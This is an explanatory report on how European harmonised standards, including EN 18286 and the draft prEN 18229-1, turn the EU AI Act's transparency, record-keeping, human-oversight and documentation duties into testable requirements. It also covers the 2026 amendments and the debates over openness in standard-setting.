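# How harmonised technical standards turn AI transparency obligations into testable requirements

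## What does the EU AI Act require systems and their makers to disclose?

The Artificial Intelligence Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act sorts AI systems by the risk they pose and attaches duties to each level. Many of those duties concern transparency, meaning what a company has to record, explain or disclose about a system, and to whom. The Act mostly states these duties as results to reach and leaves the technical detail to standards, which are documents in which specialists agree on how to do something and how to check it.

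According to the European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, the law is needed partly because people often cannot find out why an AI system made a particular decision. This can make it hard to tell whether the system unfairly disadvantaged a job applicant or a benefit claimant.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems, largely because the standards were late. Many guides written before then still show the old dates.

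### Who owes the duties, and for which systems

Most of the duties fall on the provider. Under the definitions in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up edition of the amended Act, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether or not it charges. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. If a software company sells a CV-sorting program and a bank uses it to shortlist applicants, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. This also applies if the software company is outside the EU, as long as it sells the program there or the bank uses the output there.

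The Act has four levels of risk. The highest covers nine banned practices, such as social scoring. High-risk systems come next and must meet the strictest design requirements. Below them are systems such as chatbots, which mainly have to make clear to people that they are dealing with AI. Everything else, such as a spell checker, has no specific requirements, as Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) explains. A system can fall under two levels at once. For example, a chatbot that screens job applicants is high-risk and must also disclose that it is a machine.

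An AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. The first applies when the AI is itself a product, or a safety component of a product, under the EU legislation listed in Annex I of the Act, and that legislation requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. The Commission gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example. The second applies when the system's use is listed in Annex III, which includes recruitment, exam scoring, credit scoring and remote biometric identification. A provider may conclude that its Annex III system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but it must then document that assessment and register the system. Systems that profile people never qualify for this exemption.

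The 2026 amendment narrowed the product route. A feature that only assists the user or optimises performance does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The amendment also moved AI in machinery to a separate regime under the EU's machinery law.

Both routes look at what a system is for. A large neural network and a simple statistical model face the same transparency article if both rank job applicants, although one is far harder to understand than the other. (A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, and the companies that make them.)

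### The law sets results and standards supply methods

The Act follows a model the EU already uses for toys, medical devices and other products. Legislation sets essential requirements, which are results a product must achieve, without prescribing the engineering. Article 15, for instance, requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy". A harmonised standard, meaning a European standard written at the Commission's request to support an EU law, can then specify which measurements to take and how to report them. A provider that follows such a standard gets a presumption of conformity, a legal assumption that its system meets the requirements the standard covers.

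Following the standards is voluntary, but Article 17 requires a provider that does not apply them in full to set out how else it will comply. The European Commission's *Annex IV*, which lists the contents of a system's technical file, similarly requires the provider to list the harmonised standards it applied or, if it applied none, to give "a detailed description of the solutions adopted". The list is much less work to write and defend than the description. Some product law lets a manufacturer skip the outside assessor if it has applied harmonised standards. Under the amended Article 43, the manufacturer keeps that option only if it has also applied standards, or equivalent specifications from the Commission, covering all the Act's high-risk requirements.

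### Five duties and a right

"Transparency" in the Act covers several duties with different audiences. The table adds the right to an explanation, which the Act gives to individuals.

| Duty or right | Provision | Who owes it | Who benefits | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic records | Article 12 | Provider | Whoever monitors or investigates the system | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
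| Information for deployers | Article 13 | Provider | Deployer | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Human oversight | Article 14 | Provider, partly through measures for the deployer to carry out | The people who supervise the system | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Technical documentation | Article 11, Annex IV | Provider | Authorities and outside assessors | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
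| Disclosure to the public | Article 50 | Provider or deployer | People who meet the system or its output | 2 August 2026 |
| Explanation of a decision | Article 86 | Deployer | The person affected | 2 August 2026 |

#### Records

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. These records are meant to provide traceability, the ability to reconstruct how the system operated. The logs must capture events relevant to identifying risks or substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring in use. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

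For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, the article requires the log to record at least the start and end time of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. An assessor could check a log against that list. For every other high-risk system, the provider first decides which events are relevant, and an assessor has to judge that decision before checking the log.

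#### Information for deployers

The European Commission's *Article 13* contains the Act's central transparency requirement. Providers must design high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret the output and make appropriate use of it. The system must also come with instructions for use, which have to contain at least:

- the identity and contact details of the provider and of any authorised representative;
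- the system's intended purpose;
- the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity to expect, with the accuracy metrics and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect those levels;
- known or foreseeable circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights;
- where applicable, the system's technical capabilities to provide information "relevant to explain its output";
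- when appropriate, its performance for specific persons or groups;
- when appropriate, specifications for input data and other relevant information about the training, validation and testing data;
- where applicable, information that enables deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately;
- any changes to the system and its performance that the provider planned at the time of the first conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the requirements);
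- the human oversight measures, including technical measures that help deployers interpret outputs;
- the computing resources needed, the expected lifetime, and maintenance, including software updates;
- where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs.

An assessor can check most of this, at least by confirming that the information is there and comparing a stated accuracy figure with test results. The item on explaining outputs is weaker because it applies only "where applicable". On its plain wording, a provider whose system has no explanation feature has nothing to describe under it.

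The general design duty still applies to that provider, but how much it requires depends on what "interpret" means. Suppose a loan officer sees a score of 0.8 and knows from the instructions that about eight in ten applicants with that score repaid. In one sense, the officer has interpreted the output. Knowing which factors produced this applicant's score would go further, and is usually called explainability. Understanding how the model's inner workings turned the application into a score would go further still, and researchers call this interpretability. Article 13 refers to interpreting the output and does not mention inner workings. It also ties the type and degree of transparency to what providers and deployers need to meet their other obligations. This suggests a practical threshold, which knowing the repayment rate for a score might sometimes meet.

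Article 9, on risk management, requires testing to ensure that a system complies with all the high-risk requirements, which, read literally, include those in Article 13. Providers must test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined beforehand. Article 15 directs the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy and robustness, but Article 13 has no such provision and does not specify a metric for whether a deployer can interpret an output. Someone has to devise one, and a standard could do so.

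#### Human oversight

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, monitor it for anomalies, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely.

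They must also be able "to correctly interpret" the output, taking into account, for example, "the interpretation tools and methods available". The word "correctly" implies that an interpretation can be wrong, so an assessor could in principle show overseers a set of outputs, ask what each one means, and count the mistakes. But the reference to available tools makes the duty depend on the state of the art, and the article sets no pass mark. A stop button is much easier to test, because the assessor can press it and check whether the system stops.

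#### Documentation for authorities

The European Commission's *Article 11* requires the provider to draw up technical documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. The documentation is for national authorities and notified bodies, the outside assessors that member states designate. The article gives deployers and the public no right to it. The provider must keep it available to authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market.

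Annex IV requires more detail than the instructions for use. It covers the general logic of the system and its algorithms, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system is meant to optimise, its architecture, the origin of its training data, and the test procedures, with dated and signed test reports. The provider must also assess which technical measures deployers need to interpret outputs. These are all descriptions and test records, and the list does not include the trained model itself. Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept.

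Many AI systems contain a model or component from another company, which the provider may not know enough about to document. Article 25 therefore requires the provider and its supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The 2026 amendment also spelled out the original provider's duties when another company takes over as provider, for example by turning an existing system into a high-risk one. The original provider must give the new one adequate technical documentation, an account of known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. It can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

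#### Disclosure to the public

Article 50 of the AI Act applies whether or not a system is high-risk. Providers must ensure people know they are interacting with an AI system, unless that is obvious, and must mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. Deployers must inform people exposed to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation. They must also disclose deepfakes and AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. Most of these duties have exceptions for law enforcement. Providers and deployers must give people the required information by their first interaction or exposure.

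These duties require disclosing that AI is involved. A chatbot can comply fully even if nobody, including its maker, can explain why it gave a particular answer.

#### The right to an explanation

*Article 86* of the AI Act is the only provision here that an affected individual can use to learn about a particular decision. It covers decisions that a deployer makes based on output from an Annex III system, except one used in critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give the person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

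BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, campaigned for this right and wants the explanations to be good enough for people to challenge a decision effectively. An opinion piece published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, is more sceptical because the right covers only some high-risk systems and is overshadowed by a similar right in the EU's data protection law. The wording of the right partly supports this scepticism, since a bank could describe the part that a credit score played, and the main reasons for refusing a loan, without knowing how the model arrived at the score.

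The right to an explanation under Article 86 starts on 2 August 2026, according to the unofficial site artificialintelligenceact.eu (*Article 86*), and the amendment left that date unchanged. But the EU postponed until December 2027 both the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk and the provider's duty to give deployers the information they would need for an explanation. One can argue that appearing in Annex III is enough to trigger the right before then, though the amending regulation does not address the question.

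### The amended dates

The high-risk rules for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. Article 50 kept its date of 2 August 2026, except that providers of generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking content. The European Commission published guidelines on Article 50 in July 2026.

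The legislators' reasons, given in the recitals of the amending regulation, were the late arrival of standards and other guidance and member states' slowness in setting up authorities. Without standards, providers would have had to work out for themselves what "sufficiently transparent" requires, at higher cost and with a risk that countries would interpret the law differently. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 for delivery by April 2025, then extended the deadline to August 2025, and the standards bodies missed both dates. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and the others, including those on transparency, were still in development.

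Some systems may be exempt from the high-risk rules for much longer. Under the amended Article 111, the rules cover a system already on the market when they start to apply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The recitals apply this to a whole type and model, so a company that lawfully sells one unit before the deadline can keep selling identical ones without meeting Article 13. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

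The amended Article 113 does not provide for a further delay if the standards are late again. Unless the EU changes the law once more, a company that launches new recruitment software after 2 December 2027 will have to make its output interpretable to employers, even if no standard explains how.

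## How does a legal duty become a clause in a European standard?

The EU's harmonised standards come from CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, and CENELEC, its counterpart for electrical technology. According to Euronews (2025), the two consist of 34 national standardisation bodies. The Commission can ask them for a standard, comment on drafts and refuse to recognise the finished standard, but outside experts write the text and the national bodies vote on it.

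A standard for the AI Act normally goes through seven stages:

1. The Commission issues a standardisation request, a decision that sets out which standards it wants and what they must cover.
2. A technical committee of CEN and CENELEC drafts the standard.
3. The Commission assesses the draft.
4. In the enquiry, the national bodies comment and vote on the draft, which carries the prefix prEN.
5. In the formal vote, they vote on the final draft, or FprEN.
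6. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard as an EN.
7. The Commission reviews the published standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette.

The presumption of conformity starts only with the last step. A company can follow a standard before then, but gets no special legal protection for doing so.

### What the Commission asked for

*Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (European Commission, 2025, C(2025) 3871) replaced the Commission's original request, which predated the final Act, with one that reflects the Act's final text. The new request covers ten areas, including record-keeping, transparency and human oversight. Technical documentation has no standard of its own, so CEN and CENELEC must cover Article 11 in the other standards, particularly the one on quality management.

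An annex to the request sets the rules for all ten areas. The important rule for testing requires standards to include, "where applicable", procedures for verification, validation and testing, "objectively verifiable criteria", and workable methods for assessing compliance. The request does not define an objectively verifiable criterion, but a fair reading is that two competent assessors looking at the same system should reach the same answer. For example, "The instructions state the system's error rate on a named dataset" would qualify, but "The instructions are clear" would not. The request also has no rule for deciding when such criteria are applicable, so the drafters decide first, and the Commission can disagree when it assesses their work.

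The standards must also take account of the state of the art. The annex defines this as a developed stage of technical capability, based on consolidated findings, that the field accepts as good practice. It does not necessarily include "the latest scientific research still in an experimental stage". This limit is reasonable because a method that works for one research group on one model may be of no use to an assessor elsewhere. Drafters can therefore leave out new techniques for examining the inside of a neural network without breaching the request, although the definition does not forbid them from including one they think is mature enough.

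The request's section on transparency adds almost nothing to the Act. One of its two sentences calls for specifications on transparency and on the information that deployers receive, and the other requires those specifications to "comprehensively cover all elements referred to in Article 13". Article 13 contains no metric, so the drafters still have to devise one.

The section on accuracy is much more demanding. The standards must require providers to select accuracy metrics, declare them, and measure them reliably. Accuracy here means how well a system performs its task, which is broader than any one statistic. Where justified, the standards must also set out metrics for particular kinds of system. The section on human oversight only repeats the two-sentence formula used for transparency. The general part of the annex refers readers to this section for sector-specific oversight requirements,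 but the section contains none.

### From working group to vote

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint technical committee for AI, JTC 21, in June 2021, according to the European Commission's questions and answers on AI standards. Experts join through their national standards bodies and do most of the drafting in working groups.

The draft standard on transparency, prEN 18229-1, also covers logging and human oversight. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the working group circulated a revised version in December 2025, with the editor's answers to experts' comments. Experts had until 4 January to challenge an answer, and the group reviewed the challenges on 7 and 9 January. It then sent the draft to the Commission.

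Small changes in wording at this stage can determine whether a clause is testable. In standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. If the group changes "the provider shall test whether users interpret the output correctly" to "should test", a provider that skips the test can still conform to the standard.

The Commission follows the drafting without taking part in it. EU officials registered as "European Counsellors" attend JTC 21's meetings, where they check drafts against the aims of the Act and raise problems early. The request also encourages public authorities to take part at every stage, partly to avoid objections to a finished standard.

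The Commission uses outside consultants to assess harmonised standards in general. A team at the consultancy EY manages them, according to CEN's *The Annex Z* (2024), a presentation for standards committees. The *Common checklist for ESOs* from ETSI, the European standards body for telecommunications, gives an idea of the method. It has fields for the relevant law and the relevant point of the Commission's request, followed by criteria to mark as "fulfilled" or "not fulfilled". The first criterion, whether a request covers the draft at all, is easy to check. Deciding whether a clause specifies Article 13 well enough takes judgment, and consultants have not always been consistent. In a question-and-answer document on electromagnetic compatibility, CEN-CENELEC (2021) responded to a complaint that the same consultant had sometimes given contradictory assessments of successive drafts. It advised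 recording how the committee had dealt with each earlier comment and sending that record with the next draft.

The draft then goes to enquiry, where it needs the support of enough national members, representing a large enough share of the population, to pass. The enquiry is normally the last opportunity to change the substance of a standard. According to the same document, once the formal vote starts, the committee can change only the annexes that link the standard to the law.

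### How a clause gets its legal meaning

Those annexes connect a technical document to an article of the Act. CEN's version is Annex ZA (the request uses the general name "Annex Z"), a table that matches the standard's clauses to legal requirements. In CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the enquiry draft of the quality management standard, Annex ZA takes up about two pages near the end.

Clause 6.3 of a future standard might, for example, require the instructions for use to give error rates for each age group. If the table in Annex ZA matches that clause to the item in Article 13 on performance for specific groups, a provider that follows the clause can claim a presumption of conformity on that item once the Commission has cited the standard. If the table omits the clause, following it may still be good practice but gives the provider no presumption of conformity. The request requires a clear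 distinction between clauses that are necessary for compliance and those that are not.

When a standard covers only part of a requirement, Annex ZA must also identify the part left out. For example, if the transparency standard specified the contents of the instructions in detail but did not address whether deployers can interpret the output, the annex would have to identify that gap. The provider would then need another way to meet that part of Article 13.

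A case from another field shows how much the Commission relies on the table. EN ISO 20387, a standard for biobanks, began as an international standard, and CEN added an Annex Z to it through an amendment in 2024. The Commission then assessed the amended standard with CEN, found that it satisfied the requirements it aimed to cover, and cited it.

A standard may define a term differently from the Act as long as it does not contradict the Act. Annex ZA must then point out the difference and state that the Act's definition prevails when someone uses the standard to comply. This matters for transparency because engineers and lawyers use words such as "interpret" and "explain" differently.

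Many standards also depend on other documents through normative references, which make all or part of another document a requirement of the standard. If a transparency standard required providers to measure accuracy "in accordance with" a second standard, an assessor would need both. If the second referred to a third, the assessor would need all three. Under the request, drafters are to avoid such chains. They also may not present a clause as covering a legal requirement if it merely refers to another standard that addresses that requirement. Otherwise Annex ZA could list a standard as covering all of Article 13 even though the standard itself contained hardly any specifications.

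### Taking over international standards

Much technical work on AI standards takes place outside Europe's system, at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The Vienna Agreement between ISO and CEN is meant to avoid duplicating work. Under it and similar agreements, CEN and CENELEC can refer to an international standard in a European one, adopt an international standard in full, or develop a text in parallel with ISO or IEC.

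ISO/IEC 24970, on logging, is an example of parallel development led by ISO/IEC. Its European enquiry ran until 10 February 2026. In its newsletter, ETUC expected the standard to support Article 12 "at least in part" if the Commission assesses it positively.

The Commission prefers international standards when they fit. But the request allows harmonised standards to build on them only if they are compatible with the Act's purpose and approach, including its definitions and its protection of fundamental rights. ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems, did not qualify because, according to the Commission's questions and answers, its goals and definitions do not match those of the quality management system that the Act requires. The Commission therefore asked for a new standard.

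CEN and CENELEC put ISO/IEC 42001 out to enquiry with the aim of adopting it directly as a European standard. According to ETUC's newsletter, it is not intended to become a harmonised standard under the Act. A buyer could easily miss the distinction, because a supplier may truthfully advertise that it follows a European standard on AI management and still have no presumption of conformity.

### What citation changes

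After CEN and CENELEC publish a standard, the Commission reviews its substance and decides whether to cite it. In a reply included in a European Ombudsman document, the Commission writes that manufacturers relying on cited standards are "automatically deemed compliant" with the corresponding law. In its questions and answers, it says more carefully that the presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof, so a public authority has to disprove conformity.

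Suppose an authority doubts that employers can interpret a recruitment program's scores. The provider has to show that its own solution meets Article 13, unless it has followed a cited standard on the point. In that case, the authority has to show that the program still falls short of the Act. In practice, most of the checking is then likely to concern the standard's clauses. A vague clause would favour the provider, because the authority would find it hard to show a breach of either the clause or the article behind it.

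The Commission can refuse to cite a standard that does not satisfy the requirements it aims to cover. Companies could still use the standard, but without the presumption of conformity. Under Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012, the EU's general law on standardisation, a member state or the European Parliament can also object to a harmonised standard. The Commission can then withhold the citation, restrict it to part of the standard, or withdraw it.

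### The first standard through the process

EN 18286 is the only AI Act standard to have completed this process so far. It covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires providers to have. Its development overlapped with an attempt to speed up the whole programme.

Between 14 and 16 October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two main changes. First, a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts and then send them to the working groups "for information and final comments". Second, a draft that passed its enquiry could skip the formal vote. JTC 21 would deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard,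 which it would start immediately after publication.

The second change matters most for the wording. Normally, a national body can vote yes at the enquiry and still ask the committee to tighten a vague clause before the final text. Under the shortcut, the vague clause stays in the published standard until the next edition. Companies would design their systems around it, and if the Commission cites the standard, the clause carries a presumption of conformity. A national body that wants the clause tightened therefore has a reason to vote no at the enquiry.

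In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, reports heated debates among the hundreds of experts involved over working methods, participation rules and governance. He sees in these debates a tension between speed and technical quality. CEN and CENELEC present the package as exceptional and temporary. They point out that the working groups still see each draft and that the enquiry remains open to all national members and stakeholders. They also say they consulted the "Annex III organisations", which represent interests such as those of consumers and workers. This Annex III is part of the standardisation regulation, not the AI Act.

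The enquiry is a real check, as the vote on EN 18286 soon showed. But a small group now makes many of the early choices on the six drafts, and an expert who sees a text only for final comments has less chance of changing its structure. Complaints about openness have continued. In late November 2026, Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make the development of EU standards for AI more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

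The enquiry on prEN 18286 opened on 30 October 2025, according to the online reference site Longterm Wiki, and closed at the end of January 2026. The draft failed to meet either approval threshold, the number of members in favour or the share of the population they represent, and drew 1,288 comments, according to ETUC's newsletter. The editor prepared a response to the comments, and the experts scheduled a five-day meeting in London in early March to examine requests for reconsideration.

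The shortcut is open only to drafts with a positive enquiry, so the January vote did not qualify this draft for it. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. BSI, the British national standards body, confirms in *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) that the standard had been published by 24 July.

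The consumer organisation ANEC, whose experts had contributed from the beginning, welcomed the approval of EN 18286. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), ANEC says the standard turns legal requirements into "practical processes which can be verified". CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerates when it says the standard "changes everything". EN 18286 covers how a company organises its work, so a provider that follows it still has no harmonised standard for whether a deployer can interpret the system's output.

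The Commission cited EN 18286 through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, which Digital Policy Alert dates to 14 October 2026. It announced the citation on 19 October, according to the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es' report *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. The standard took about eight and a half months to go from the start of the enquiry to adoption, and another three months to be cited.

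### Deadlines and what happens after them

Article 1 of the request sets an extended deadline of 31 August 2025 for the standards, and Article 3 sets the same date for the final report. Some accounts mention an August 2026 deadline, possibly through confusion with the date when the high-risk rules were originally due to apply. Smith, for instance, uses "August 2026 deadline" in a passage about implementing the Act.

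The Commission adopted the request on 23 June 2025 with an unrealistic deadline ten weeks away. CEN-CENELEC had told Euronews in April that the work would extend into 2026. The Commission also gave CEN and CENELEC two months to submit an updated work programme, so a programme submitted on its due date would have arrived about a week before the standards were due.

Under Article 41 of the Act, the missed deadline could allow the Commission to write its own rules, called common specifications, which give the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. The Commission can also do this if the standards bodies reject its request, or if they deliver standards that do not comply with the request or pay too little attention to fundamental rights. In every case, there must be no cited standard that covers the requirements, and none expected within a reasonable period. The Commission might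 find that last condition hard to meet because a transparency draft is already in progress. If it later cites a standard on the same requirements, it must repeal the overlapping specifications.

The request expires on 28 February 2027. According to a recital, the expiry date provides legal certainty about the request's validity "after its execution", which assumes that the work will be finished by then. The decision has no rule for unfinished drafts. CEN and CENELEC could keep writing, because they do not need the Commission's permission to produce a European standard. However, the standardisation regulation defines a harmonised standard as one adopted on the basis of a Commission request, so a new or extended request would be the safest course for a draft still unfinished in March 2027. The Commission replaced the 2023 request partly to extend its expiry date, so there is a precedent. EN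 18286 should keep its status, because its citation rests on a separate decision.

Some drafts will probably need that extension. In February 2026, JTC 21 aimed to submit its drafts on bias and on datasets to the Commission by 15 June, before their enquiries began. Even if the enquiries had opened immediately, drafts moving at the pace of EN 18286 would have reached adoption around the end of February 2027.

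The high-risk rules start to apply on 2 December 2027. EN 18286 took 349 days from the opening of its enquiry to citation. At that pace, a transparency standard would have to enter enquiry by about 18 December 2026 for providers to be able to rely on it when the rules start. A positive first vote could shorten the process, particularly if JTC 21 then skips the formal vote, but skipping it would mean that comments on the standard's transparency clauses have to wait for the second edition.

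## Who writes the standards, and who can read them?

JTC 21's online platform lists each expert under the national standards body that appointed them, but does not show who employs them. An engineer from a large software company and a law professor from the same country therefore look alike on the list. The European Commission described this way of listing experts on 12 February 2026 in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the EU's institutions.

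### Members of the committee

Company staff, consultants, academics, public officials and people from civil society organisations take part in writing the standards. Seven Commission officials follow the work as non-voting observers, including five from the AI Office unit that supervises how the Act is put into practice.

The EU also pays the four "Annex III organisations" to take part. Small Business Standards (SBS), which represents small firms, runs Working Group 2, where experts draft the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. ETUC, the trade union confederation, leads a task group on inclusiveness. The environmental coalition ECOS mostly observes. Other participants include 5Rights, which campaigns for children's rights online, Equinet, a network of equality bodies, and the non-profit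 Algorithm Audit.

The EU gives SBS an average of €1.65 million a year, ANEC €1.37 million, ECOS €833,000 and ETUC €366,000. This money covers all their standards work, of which AI is a small part. The four organisations can argue for a clause in a working group, but the national bodies vote on the draft.

In March 2025 the inclusiveness task group sent participants a questionnaire about their nationality, their gender and the interests they represent. According to the Commission, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

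This figure is less reliable than it seems. The Commission did not say how many experts answered, and people who skip a questionnaire may differ from those who fill it in. A self-employed consultant who works mainly for technology companies might also identify as independent. The public cannot see how large each group was, because the full results are on the committee's platform, which requires a login.

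Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, calls AI standard-setting "heavily unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies". Its claim and the survey result could both be true, because a headcount does not measure how many meetings each person attends or how much text they write. A large company can pay several people to do this work full-time. The Commission acknowledges that long procedures and the cost of taking part make it harder for the Annex III organisations to participate. But it argues that industry should have a central role, because the work needs technical expertise and companies are the main users of the standards.

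### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In May 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2. It had received no answer by 16 July, when it complained to the Ombudsman. The Commission answered the request in late August, saying that it did not receive agendas and minutes directly and held no documents showing the experts' affiliations.

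The complaint asked for rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups. Affiliations, minutes and working documents would become public, and consultants would have to name their clients.

European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho opened case 1974/2025/MIK on 26 September 2025 with 13 questions to the Commission. In her opening letter, published as *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she objected to an earlier statement in which the Commission denied responsibility for what the standards bodies produce and how. She found this hard to reconcile with the case law. In the 2016 *James Elliott Construction* ruling, the EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission must subject the work on harmonised standards to "detailed monitoring".

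In its February reply, the Commission accepted that it has a central role before, during and after drafting, but maintained that the technical content belongs to the standards bodies. These are private organisations whose rules keep working documents inside the organisations that cooperate in the work. When participants use information from a meeting that is not in the official minutes, a code of conduct also bars them from identifying the other attendees or their employers.

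The Commission rejected the expert-group model because members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. That rule would exclude the companies that make AI systems from JTC 21. This is a good argument against the conflict-of-interest rule, but not against publishing affiliations, which would exclude nobody. On disclosure, the Commission replied only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model. A list of employers seems unlikely to reduce sales of standards, although publishing working drafts might.

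Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, thanked the Commission for its detailed answers in a letter of 30 April 2026 (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*), but asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission has legal means to require more openness.

The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. According to her case summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. In her view, the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She still suggested that it use the means it has to encourage those bodies to be more transparent. The headline of her 27 November press release mentioned only this suggestion, so a reader could easily miss that she had found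 no maladministration.

The suggestions do not bind the Commission, and CEN and CENELEC are outside the Ombudsman's remit. But the Commission has some leverage over them through its standardisation request, which already obliges them to report every six months on how they have involved small firms and civil society. If the Commission extends or replaces the request when it expires in February 2027, it could try to add a condition on publishing affiliations.

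### The ruling on access to standards

CEN and CENELEC hold the copyright in their standards, and the national bodies sell them, so a company or a member of the public may have to pay to find out what a standard supporting EU law requires.

The Court of Justice ruled on public access to harmonised standards on 5 March 2024 in *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission* (C-588/21 P). Two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for copies of harmonised standards, mainly on toy safety, and the Commission had refused. EU law on access to documents lets an institution refuse when disclosure would harm someone's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The Court found such an interest, reasoning that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects and that people must be able to consult the law.

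Since then, the Commission has had to disclose such standards on request. The ruling did not abolish the copyright in them or stop national bodies from selling them. In their response to the EU's single market strategy, CEN and CENELEC (2025) accepted "free readability" of harmonised standards but wanted to keep their copyright. People could then read a standard without paying, but might not be allowed to copy it into a manual or testing software.

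In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission read the ruling narrowly, arguing that a harmonised standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, because it has no legal effect before then. The Commission therefore considers drafts, minutes and agendas to be outside the ruling, and says it must refuse access to them to protect CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests.

The first half of this argument is sound, since the Court did rely on legal effects. But the ruling does not exclude another overriding public interest in the drafting documents. Corporate Europe Observatory argues that their influence on fundamental rights creates one. Anjinho pointed out in her April letter that the Court had taken no position on agendas, minutes and lists of participants, so the question is still open.

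By the Commission's reasoning, EN 18286, the quality management standard cited in October 2026, is now part of EU law and anyone can request a copy, but the draft on transparency, logging and human oversight is not part of EU law.

### Whether a technical committee should decide

The argument about openness matters more because the standards cover more than engineering. Anjinho noted in the opening letter that CEN and CENELEC also have to make "broader discretionary choices" about the right level of safety and protection of fundamental rights.

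Suppose a standard required providers of recruitment software to test whether recruiters interpret its scores correctly. Someone would have to decide how many mistakes are acceptable, and whether the software may perform worse for older applicants than for younger ones. Statisticians can measure the error rates, but how much error an applicant should have to accept is a political question that the Act leaves open.

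BEUC's *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) proposed that EU law name areas where standards may not be used to support legislation, such as the definition of ethical values or fundamental rights. It also called for laws detailed enough to leave standards bodies little room for interpretation. Under that approach, lawmakers would have had to say more in the AI Act about what "sufficiently transparent" means.

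At a hearing in March 2026, Alejandro Moledo del Río of the European Disability Forum argued that the EU should not outsource harmonised standards at all, according to highlights published by the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC, 2026). He said an accountable public body with balanced membership should develop them instead, as the US Access Board does for accessibility.

ANEC wants to keep the present system but tighten it. In its position on the revision of the standardisation regulation, it calls for clearer requests from the Commission, so that standards follow political decisions already taken. The Commission would keep final responsibility for compliance with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and a permanent multidisciplinary team would replace the outside consultants who assess standards.

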